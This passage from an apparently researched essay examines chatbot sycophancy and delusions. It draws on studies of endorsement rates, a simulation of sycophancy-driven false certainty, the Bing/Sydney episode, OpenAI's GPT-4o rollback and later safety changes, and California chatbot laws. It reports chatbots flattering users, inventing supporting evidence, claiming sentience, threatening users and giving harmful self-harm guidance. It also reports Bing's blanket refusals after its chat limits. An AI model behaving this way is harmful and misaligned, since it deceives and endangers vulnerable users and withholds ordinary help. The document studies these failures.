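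The researchers calculated an "action endorsement rate", which is the share of answers that approved of what a user had done or planned to do, out of those that explicitly approved or disapproved. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the human rate was 39% and the models' rate was "48% higher". The models' rate was therefore about 58% if the increase is relative to the human rate, or about 87% if it is 48 percentage points.

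The second reading fits the data better. The Decoder describes the paper's chart as showing models between 38 and 55 points above the human rate, so the average must lie in that range. Stanford University (2026) also says the 49% covers both the advice requests and a set of Reddit posts. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate for those posts was 0%. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. A percentage increase from zero is undefined, so the combined figure makes sense only in points. On general advice, the models therefore approved more than twice as often as people did, and the headline understated the gap.

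A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Models endorsed 47% of them, but the paper gives no human rate for comparison.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the effects on people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. Those who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. The researchers didn't include a neutral version because participants often took neutral answers as approval, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism.

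The experiments concern everyday disputes and don't measure delusions. Refusing to apologise to a flatmate is a different problem from believing you have broken the world's encryption. The October 2025 preprint does mention "isolated media reports" of delusions as background, and the final paper cites Hill's June article.

The experiments bear on two of the attorneys general's concerns. A warm, human-like style did not change how far sycophantic answers shifted people's judgement of a conflict, so making a chatbot sound more mechanical would probably not reduce that effect. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI did not reduce it either. That result doesn't directly test the warning in the fourth demand, which would cover harmful outputs as well as AI authorship. But the warning, though the easiest demand to check, may do little. ChatGPT already displayed the words "ChatGPT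 can make mistakes" throughout Brooks's conversation.

### One category or several?

One argument for grouping these failures is that they occur together. Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They used a language model to label the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also tended to continue for longer after romantic messages or claims of sentience.

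Those figures have limitations. Over a third of the chatbots' messages summarised what the user had said, which the researchers counted as a form of sycophancy, although good listeners do it too. The study also had no comparison group and excluded conversations that showed no sign of delusion, so the same behaviour may be common in harmless chats. Journalists referred some of the participants, so the sample partly reflects which cases had already attracted the press.

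*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that sycophancy and hallucination interact with a user's existing vulnerabilities. A chatbot that flatters a user can also invent evidence to support its praise. In Brooks's case, ChatGPT's false report about encryption made its earlier praise look justified, and the praise gave him a reason to trust the report.

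*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to separate the two failures. A simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each of 100 rounds, she states one of the two claims, usually the one she finds more likely. The chatbot then draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot chooses at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the claim she just stated, inventing evidence if necessary. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief correctly given that assumption.

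Each report multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. To become 99% sure of the false claim, the user needs odds of 99 to 1. That takes 12 more reports for the false claim than for the true one, since 1.5¹² is about 130. This rarely happens with an impartial chatbot, because only 40% of its reports support the false claim.

Now suppose the chatbot is sycophantic but never lies. When the user voices the false claim, the chatbot can back her up if at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports it, which has a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance of happening. Most of what she hears in those rounds therefore supports the false claim, even though all of it is true.

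When the chatbot was always sycophantic and could invent evidence, half of the simulated users became 99% sure of the false claim. Fewer did when it could make only true statements, or when users knew it might be sycophantic. But even with both measures in place, a chatbot that was sycophantic in 20% to 50% of its replies made more users falsely certain than an impartial one did. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, without sycophancy, also misled some users, but among those who trusted the chatbot, it misled fewer than the sycophantic one did.

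The simulated user has nobody else to ask, whereas Brooks eventually asked Gemini, so we can infer little about real people from the exact rates. But whatever the rates, a chatbot that never hallucinates could still lead people astray by telling them only selected truths, which is a strong argument against relying on one remedy.

A merged category can be useful for finding cases. A family that reports a relative's breakdown shouldn't have to work out whether the chatbot made something up, flattered the user or lost its safeguards, and a regulator can reasonably investigate all three. But reducing the category's total is a poor target. Suppose that among 1,000 chatbot answers, 400 contain only a harmless human-like phrase, 60 contain a false statement and 40 mislead someone by reinforcing a mistaken belief. Under the attorneys general's definition, all 500 are delusional outputs. Removing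 the human-like phrases would cut the total by 80% without correcting a false statement or challenging a mistaken belief. Counting each type of failure separately would show this.

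## Whether coverage changed what AI companies work on

A company can know about a failure for years without delaying a product because of it. News coverage adds little to what such a company's own researchers have already measured, but it can make the problem harder to ignore. The question is therefore whether coverage raised the priority of failures that companies already knew about. Enough dated documents exist to test this in three cases: Microsoft's Bing chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o update, and OpenAI's later changes for distressed users and teenagers.

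### Bing's five-question limit

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of testers a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Testers soon posted conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them or said it loved them. The programmer Simon Willison collected some of the weirdest on a page that drew more than a million visitors, he recalls in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023).

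In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post of 15 February, Microsoft said that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that didn't match "our designed tone". Microsoft suggested that long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone. The company was considering a tool for starting afresh and expected that most people would never run into the problem.

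The next day the New York Times published Roose (2023), *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. Over two hours the chatbot had called itself Sydney, said it loved Kevin Roose and told him he was not happily married. On 17 February, Microsoft limited testers to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It announced the limits in a second instalment of *The new Bing & Edge*, giving the same reason as before and adding that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

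Within two days, Microsoft went from considering a reset button to imposing a strict limit, though its diagnosis hadn't changed. Its data on long chats can't have changed much in that time either, but the publicity had. Roose doesn't deserve all the credit, since Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session* (2023) places the decision days after reports by several media outlets. In a conversation with Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press, for example, Bing compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

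Publication dates can also mislead, because a reporter's request for comment can influence a company before the article appears. Roose had the conversation on the evening of 14 February and interviewed Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, about it the next day. The first blog post, which mentions "a few 2 hour chat sessions", appeared on the same day as the interview. According to SupplyChainBrain, a trade site, Scott told the Times that Microsoft was considering limiting the length of conversations.

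Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later gave unusually direct evidence that news coverage had prompted a fix. In CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, the interviewer asked how he had reacted to the reports by Roose and others. "We better fix this right away," he said, and claimed that engineers did so within 24 hours. The limits came three days after Roose's conversation but one day after his article, so Smith seems to have been counting from the article. He had a reason to exaggerate the company's speed, but less reason to say that journalists had prompted the fix.

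For comparison, a user in India, Deepa Gupta, had complained about the same chatbot in November 2022, writing on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot, named Sydney, had become rude. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft acknowledged that it had begun testing a chat feature called Sydney in India in late 2020. The employee who answered Gupta apparently did not understand what was happening.

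Microsoft made no visible change in the almost three months after Gupta complained, but made one the day after the Times's front-page story. The cases differ in other ways, since Gupta was using an earlier model, a single complaint may never have reached an engineer, and by February Microsoft was about to offer the product to millions of people. Even so, the comparison suggests that the press brought the problem to executives' attention when the company's own complaints channel had not.

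The effect didn't last. Five days after announcing the limits, Microsoft raised them to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, explaining in a third post, *The new Bing and Edge*, that many users wanted longer chats back. By the end of March, the limits were 20 turns per session and 200 per day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). Capping chats was a quick way to avoid long conversations, but the industry had not solved the underlying problem of models behaving worse as a conversation goes on.

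### The GPT-4o update, day by day

In the GPT-4o case, the order of events points away from the press.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April | OpenAI releases the update, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announces improved "intelligence and personality" |
| Friday 25 to Sunday 27 April | Users complain and post examples of absurd praise |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw the update, and late that night changes the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation |
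| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes a short explanation |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a much longer one |

Users had complained publicly about GPT-4o's sycophancy, and OpenAI had acted on the complaint, before most journalists got to the story. By 30 April, when the update had already been rolled back, several journalists had told Willison they were looking to write about the problem (Willison 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). OpenAI would almost certainly have withdrawn the update without press coverage.

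Press interest may have had more influence on how much OpenAI explained. Willison found the company's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, fairly thin, and thought it more notable that OpenAI had published one at all. In that post, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, it named the feedback, described the testing and admitted that launching the update had been "the wrong call". Nobody at OpenAI has said publicly that journalists' questions led to the second post, so the timing is only suggestive.

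According to that second post, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If Shapira and colleagues are right, this reward would have pushed the model towards sycophancy on prompts where people like being told they are right. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

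Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, ran safety tests, and had experts spend time talking to the model. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The automated test results looked good and users liked the model, although some of the experts thought it "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

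*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less flattering account of the same week, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI called the update HH internally. Four employees said that people in the A/B test had been more likely to return to HH daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and validated users too much, and three employees recalled a Slack channel for discussing its sycophancy.

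OpenAI instead wrote in its post that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Both statements could be true, since a worried discussion on Slack is not a formal test result. But if the employees are right, OpenAI released a model whose main fault its specialists had already identified.

The rollback also fixed less than it seemed to. OpenAI returned to an update from late March, known internally as GG, because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Yet Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. This helps explain why ChatGPT was still praising Allan Brooks's mathematics in May.

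Public complaints were about ChatGPT's most obvious flattery, such as saying that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Georgetown Law's brief, published in July, also lists more serious examples from the same days, including praise for a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. At that point, OpenAI still had not released technical details of its corrections or arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

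### Knowing about sycophancy and blocking a launch over it

By April 2025, leading AI companies could learn from published research, without any news coverage, that models flatter people. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had measured sycophancy in 2022, and Sharma and colleagues had linked it to human ratings in 2023. Both groups had put their test questions online, where OpenAI could have downloaded them for free. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic".

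But these older tests might not have caught the April update. A model could do well on the test by Perez and colleagues, which concerned users' stated views, while praising every business plan it was given. Sharma and colleagues came closer, because they also asked models for feedback on users' texts. OpenAI was developing its own sycophancy tests, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the main lesson it drew from the episode was to finish them faster.

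Bad results on some of OpenAI's tests did not automatically stop a release. In its second post, OpenAI wrote that its "blocking" tests, which a model must pass, mostly covered harm by malicious users, though it also tested answers about suicide and health. It used its hallucination and deception tests more "to track overall progress" than to stop a launch. It then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when users liked the model and the evidence was only qualitative.

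That admission is hard to reconcile with the theory that coverage sets priorities. "Hallucination" was the best-known AI failure and a dictionary's word of the year in 2023, yet a bad hallucination score still did not directly stop a launch at OpenAI in early 2025. If the amount of press determined priorities, hallucination should have become a reason to block launches long before sycophancy did.

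The documents that companies publish with new models, usually called system cards or model cards, show a similar pattern. OpenAI measured invented information before ChatGPT existed. Its InstructGPT paper of March 2022 reported that training on human feedback had cut the rate from 41% to 21% on tasks where the model was supposed to use only the text it was given. The GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, covered both hallucinations and jailbreaks. Google's December 2023 report on its first Gemini models gave a factual error rate of 3.8% after targeted training, down from 6.7%. Its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 covered jailbreaks.

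Sycophancy appeared in these documents later. Anthropic discussed it in the system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although its researchers had been publishing on the subject since 2022. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. In announcing Gemini 3 that November, Google promised "reduced sycophancy" but gave no figure.

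The order of events is consistent with publicity having influenced at least OpenAI in the spring of 2025. It is less consistent with publicity having influenced Anthropic, because Claude Opus 4 came out less than a month after the rollback and Anthropic already had a research programme on sycophancy. Scores from different companies are not comparable, since each company writes its own questions and decides what counts as a failure.

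In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI partly avoided this problem by testing each other's models. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it tested from either company except OpenAI's o3. In OpenAI's hallucination tests, Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors. As with OpenAI's two models on SimpleQA, the ranking can depend on whether a card reports errors or correct answers.

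By contrast, companies prioritized preventing the use of their models to make biological weapons even though there was no known victim. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied the release of more capable models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make such a weapon. By then OpenAI was also testing whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks and bioweapons before releasing them.

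Staff beliefs, government interest and the scale of the possible harm explain this work better than any focusing event does. The contrast shows that companies can act without a victim's story, though press coverage may still influence them. Allaham and colleagues found that journalists wrote a great deal about malicious use, though much of that coverage concerned scams and disinformation. Cyber misuse is a weaker example than bioweapons because cyberattacks have many victims even without AI.

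On 15 April 2025, ten days before the update that caused the sycophancy episode, OpenAI published a revised Preparedness Framework that no longer included mass manipulation among the risks to assess before release, according to Georgetown Law. That category concerned the persuasion of whole populations, so it would not necessarily have covered a chatbot that flatters one person, but it was the framework's closest category to that kind of psychological influence.

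### Distressed users and teenagers

Starting in August 2025, OpenAI announced a series of changes for people in distress and users under 18. Several came within days of a lawsuit, a hearing or an official demand.

| Date | OpenAI's announcement | Outside event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | Reminders to take a break | Newspapers had been reporting on delusions since June |
| 26 August 2025 | Plans for crisis support, parental controls and trusted contacts | The Raine family's lawsuit became public the same day |
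| 2 September 2025 | A 120-day plan, with parental controls within a month | One week after the lawsuit |
| 16 September 2025 | Age prediction and separate rules for teenagers | Senate hearing the same day; federal inquiry into seven companies opened on 11 September |
| 29 September 2025 | Details of parental controls | Senator Josh Hawley had demanded documents on 18 September |
| 27 October 2025 | New standard safety tests for mental health | Seven more lawsuits followed in November |
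| 7 May 2026 | Trusted Contact, which can alert a person the user has chosen | A court had recently grouped the mental health lawsuits together |
| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Families of school shooting victims in British Columbia had sued earlier in the year |

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI introduced the break reminders and admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The post came out on 4 August, three weeks before the Raines sued over their son's death, and it mentions work with more than 90 physicians, which must have begun earlier. The lawsuit can't have started this work, but the newspaper reports of June and July could have sped it up.

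The break reminders have the best-documented history of any of these features. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and researchers at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, which doesn't prove that heavy use was the cause. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people to take breaks, but three employees said that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI didn't pursue the idea until months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries write, "after reports of how severe the effects were on some users".

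Here internal research produced both the finding and the remedy, and outside reports seem to have made the problem urgent, though "reports" could mean news stories, user complaints or both. In March, OpenAI's leaders had received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few deputies, and Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the Times that this "got it on our radar".

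Kwon's statement deserves some weight because it could hurt OpenAI. It dates the company's awareness to March 2025, before the April update and before most of the harm in the later lawsuits. The reporters also had little reason to play down their own newspaper's influence, but they reported that users raised the alarm almost three months before Hill's first article on the subject.

The clearest written evidence of outside pressure is in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company writes that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so now. The Peak, a business newsletter, noted that the post appeared hours after news of the Raine lawsuit. OpenAI therefore admits that public cases changed when it spoke, but it does not say that they changed what its engineers were working on. A week later,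 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it said the work "has already been underway".

Companies can bring forward an announcement much more easily than a feature. OpenAI first raised the idea of a trusted contact in that August post but launched the feature more than eight months later, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Parental controls came faster, perhaps because OpenAI had started on them earlier in 2025, as it claims. When OpenAI described them on 29 September, the youth safety consultant Vaishnavi J counted three posts on teenagers in two weeks, in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025).

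The first two of those posts coincided with a Senate hearing at which parents described how ChatGPT had allegedly harmed their children. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained how the company would weigh those three aims. Business Today's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will tighten ChatGPT safety rules for teens* (2025) covered both the post and the hearing. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published the same day, mentions two weeks of expanded talks with "experts, advocacy groups and policymakers". Two days later, Senator Hawley demanded internal documents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025).

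By that point it is hardly possible to separate the effect of coverage from that of other pressures. Journalists were reporting on the lawsuit, senators were inviting the parents whom journalists had interviewed, and OpenAI was talking to groups that had read the same stories. The lawsuit would have threatened OpenAI with damages even without press coverage, but the hearing seems less likely to have happened without it.

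Besides adding new buttons and settings, OpenAI changed its safety tests. Its October announcement, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models. The updated GPT-5 did far better in both areas than the 15 August version.

| Difficult test conversations about | GPT-5, August version | GPT-5, October version | Fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
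|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% acceptable | 92% acceptable | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% acceptable | 91% acceptable | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% acceptable | 97% acceptable | 42% |

The first row is striking because OpenAI had already said in August that GPT-5 was an improvement in mental health emergencies. Both claims can be true, since OpenAI chose the October conversations because they were likely to go wrong. The clinicians' more modest figures are probably a better guide to quality than the automated ones, but the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of answers, and OpenAI wrote the standard that everyone applied.

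Nina Vasan, the Stanford psychiatrist who had read Brooks's chat, worked on an October 2025 comparison that found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. She told the Times that GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that emerged over many messages. OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations. Two and a half years after Bing, companies were still working on failures in long conversations, which Microsoft had handled by cutting conversations short.

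OpenAI promised in May 2025 to test models for sycophancy before release, seven months before the attorneys general demanded such tests, so their December letter could not have prompted that promise. The letter could still have influenced the twelve other companies that received it. It also asked companies to let outsiders test models before release and publish their findings, which OpenAI had not offered in its May post.

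ChatGPT for Teens mostly grouped existing tools under one name. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) lists additions including a reminder after 90 minutes of use within three hours and "Quiet Hours" when the chatbot is unavailable. CNA's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure* (2026) connects the launch to criticism and legal complaints that ChatGPT drove some users to suicide. OpenAI disputes the families' allegations.

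Seven weeks later, the advocacy group Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas and rated the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. If the product was meant mainly to end the bad publicity, it did not succeed.

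### What insiders remember

Former employees say the first warnings came years before any of this coverage. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 OpenAI was supplying its language model to Replika, an app whose users created AI friends and often fell in love with them. Krueger tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues shared her concern, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

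The Bing episode started another internal discussion at OpenAI, this time about models that might manipulate people. Press coverage of its partner's product may have led OpenAI to consider the subject in 2023. Nothing in the employees' accounts suggests that the discussion led to a test that could stop a release, and two years later OpenAI still had no such test for sycophancy.

These accounts have predictable biases. People who warned about a danger and then left have reason to remember their warnings as clear and ignored. Some of the current employees spoke with OpenAI's approval and had been working to make ChatGPT safer, so they were likely to describe that work favourably. Others stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, which makes their candour more plausible but their claims harder to check. The memos and Slack messages they describe would be better evidence, and some may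 become public through the lawsuits.

### The price of reacting

Each of these reactions made the product worse for some users. After Microsoft limited Bing, the chatbot answered many questions, including those about its feelings, by saying it preferred not to continue the conversation. Lesley Stahl, who interviewed Smith for CBS, tried it before and after the change and told him, "now it's not fun". People who had used long chats for ordinary searches could no longer do so because of what Microsoft called "a handful of cases".

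GPT-5 drew a different kind of complaint in August 2025. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and some people said that it was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI made it warmer within days. The improvements that OpenAI reported in October were measured against the 15 August version, which included this change. Part of that progress may therefore have come from fixing a model that the company had just made friendlier, although OpenAI said at the time that its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

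In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to four employees, he wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and he linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions. Customers could soon choose a friendlier personality.

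A company can make a chatbot less sycophantic without making it cold, because warmth concerns tone. A model can, for example, tell a user kindly that a business plan is bad. Developers also have alternatives to outright refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give a partial or general answer when a detailed one could be dangerous, which should reduce needless refusals without giving users harmful instructions.

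In 2026 OpenAI tried giving its models short summaries of safety-relevant context, so that they could recognise risks that become clear only over time. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. That is encouraging, but user preference is a poor test for sycophancy, since the people who tried the April 2025 update before its release had also preferred it.

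## How reported chatbot failures entered state law

State legislators have no way to measure how often a chatbot flatters or misleads people. They depend on what reporters, families, researchers and lobbyists tell them, so news coverage can influence a law more than it can influence a company that has its own test results. California is the best place to look for that influence because five major proposals on companion chatbots appeared there in less than two years, and its legislative committee staff publish footnoted analyses of bills.

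| Proposal | Main backers | Approach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill (SB) 243 | Senator Steve Padilla | Suicide protocols, disclosures, break reminders | Signed October 2025 |
| Assembly Bill (AB) 1064 | Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan; Common Sense Media | No companion chatbots for children if they could foreseeably cause certain harms | Vetoed October 2025 |
| Ballot measure | OpenAI and Common Sense Media | Age checks, risk assessments, content limits, audits | Halted in 2026 |
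| AB 2023 | Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Bauer-Kahan | Built on the ballot measure's framework | Set aside August 2026 |
| SB 1119 | Padilla | Nearly identical to AB 2023 | Law since 10 September 2026 |

### One bill signed, one vetoed

Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Garcia campaigned for the bill with Padilla. The withdrawn GPT-4o update, the newspaper reports of delusions and the Raine family's lawsuit all came later, so none of them can have prompted the bill. However, the Raine lawsuit became public about two weeks before the Legislature's final votes.

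SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like answers, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of the later AB 2023, the law bars a company from offering such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to a crisis line. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

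SB 243's central duty is to have a protocol for preventing suicide-related harm. The protocol has to work whether the chatbot agreed with a suicidal user, raised the subject itself or lost its safeguards in a long conversation. The law has no duty on hallucination or sycophancy. Focusing on the harm is sensible when nobody knows which failure produced a reply, but it gives engineers little idea of what to fix.

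The law will also produce data that reporters could not supply. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention must publish data from the reports. These figures won't depend on which cases reach a newspaper, although better detection will raise the count, as it does with other company data.

AB 1064 was much stricter. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or illegal activity, or of sexually explicit conversation. This standard is hard for a language model to meet because developers can lower the rate of bad answers but can't prove it is zero. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm once in a million conversations would still be foreseeably capable of it.

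Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025, the day SB 243 became law. In his veto message he acknowledged that "a handful of disturbing instances" had been reported, but warned that the bill might unintentionally ban children from using chatbots altogether. He promised to work on another bill the following year.

Both bills reached the governor in the same weeks, after the same headlines, but he signed the narrow one and rejected the broad one. News coverage may help explain why both bills reached him, but it can't explain why he treated them differently.

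### A ballot measure becomes a template

In California, groups that collect enough signatures can put a proposed law directly to voters. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in early 2026 to propose a measure on chatbots and children. Backers can use the threat of such a measure to bargain with the Legislature, which generally can't change a law that voters have passed unless the law allows it.

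Other child-safety and technology groups objected to the measure's contents and to the process. On 18 March they published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, one of the critics, wrote that the measure had "numerous loopholes" and would be hard to enforce. OpenAI and Common Sense Media paused their effort that spring.

Much of the measure survived in the Legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an April analysis of AB 2023, describes that bill and SB 1119 as building on the measure's framework. Both bills were only statements of intent on 17 February. By the end of March they had detailed provisions on the same subjects as the measure: age checks, risk assessments, content, privacy, audits and enforcement.

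OpenAI therefore helped to write the outline of a law that would regulate it, although legislators could change the details. The rest of the industry was less keen. In the California Chamber of Commerce's letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition of trade groups opposed the bill as written but welcomed the subject's return to the Legislature, "where it belongs".

### What committee staff quoted

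The analyses that legislators received before voting clearly drew on news articles. Staff of the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee quote four publications at length in *Companion chatbots* (2026), written for SB 1119's first hearing in April.

| Publication | What staff used it for |
|---|---|
| NPR, December 2024 | Explaining what Character.AI is and who uses it |
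| MIT Technology Review, August 2024 | Arguing that companions that mirror their users could be addictive |
| Washington Post, December 2024 | Describing a 17-year-old who began to harm himself while using Character.AI |
| The Guardian, August 2025 | Describing Adam Raine's death and his family's allegations |

Staff introduced the last two as evidence that the concern is "not just hypothetical". Newspapers supplied the evidence that harm was happening, while much of the theory came from researchers. Even the MIT Technology Review passage comes from an essay by two researchers, which describes sycophancy as AI "reflecting whatever users believe it to be". This description differs from researchers' usual test for sycophancy, which is whether an answer changes with the user's views. It also differs from the flattery that made the word famous in 2025.

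Two errors show how the material passed from the press to one committee and then to another. The Guardian passage dates the release of GPT-4o to May 2023, a year too early, and the committee reproduced it without a correction. In the footnote, its staff dated the article to 29 August 2026, a date four months after the hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee gave the same future date in June, so its staff evidently copied the reference from the first committee.

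The NPR passage also recurs, appearing in the April and June analyses and in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 300, another of Padilla's chatbot bills. A footnote in the April analysis lists its web links as current on 16 December 2025, two months before SB 1119 existed. Staff seem to have reused a standard background text. The quotations show that coverage informed the people who briefed legislators, but they are weak evidence that any particular article led to SB 1119.

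In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave legislators a more careful account of the technology, most of it repeated from its April analysis. The committee treated hallucination and sycophancy as separate problems with separate causes. It described hallucinations as "plausible, authoritative-sounding falsehoods" and wrote that sycophancy "distorts reality" by reinforcing what the user already believes or prefers.

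This was much clearer than the attorneys general's letter, which used "delusional" for both falsehoods and human-like language. The sources were also better. For hallucination, staff cited the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues and quoted the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell from the New York Times' 2023 explainer. For sycophancy, they cited two academic papers but misreported one, presenting the "49% more often" figure from Cheng and colleagues as a comparison on deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour. The passage's heading, "GenAI dark patterns: delusions and sycophancy", still followed the letter's wording.

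The same analysis lists eight cases of alleged harm involving teenagers and young adults. Staff took five from news articles, Adam Raine's from an online newsletter, and the other two from a press release by lawyers suing OpenAI. A legislator reading the list would have had trouble distinguishing claims that reporters had checked from plaintiffs' allegations.

### Defining "sycophantic"

Versions of SB 1119 from March until August would have required companies to stop chatbots from giving children "excessively sycophantic" answers. An answer was sycophantic if it validated "a user's preferences or desires" and its main purpose or effect was "optimizing engagement", meaning keeping people using the product. It was excessively sycophantic if the validation went so far that it would probably play a substantial part in "subverting or impairing the user's autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice".

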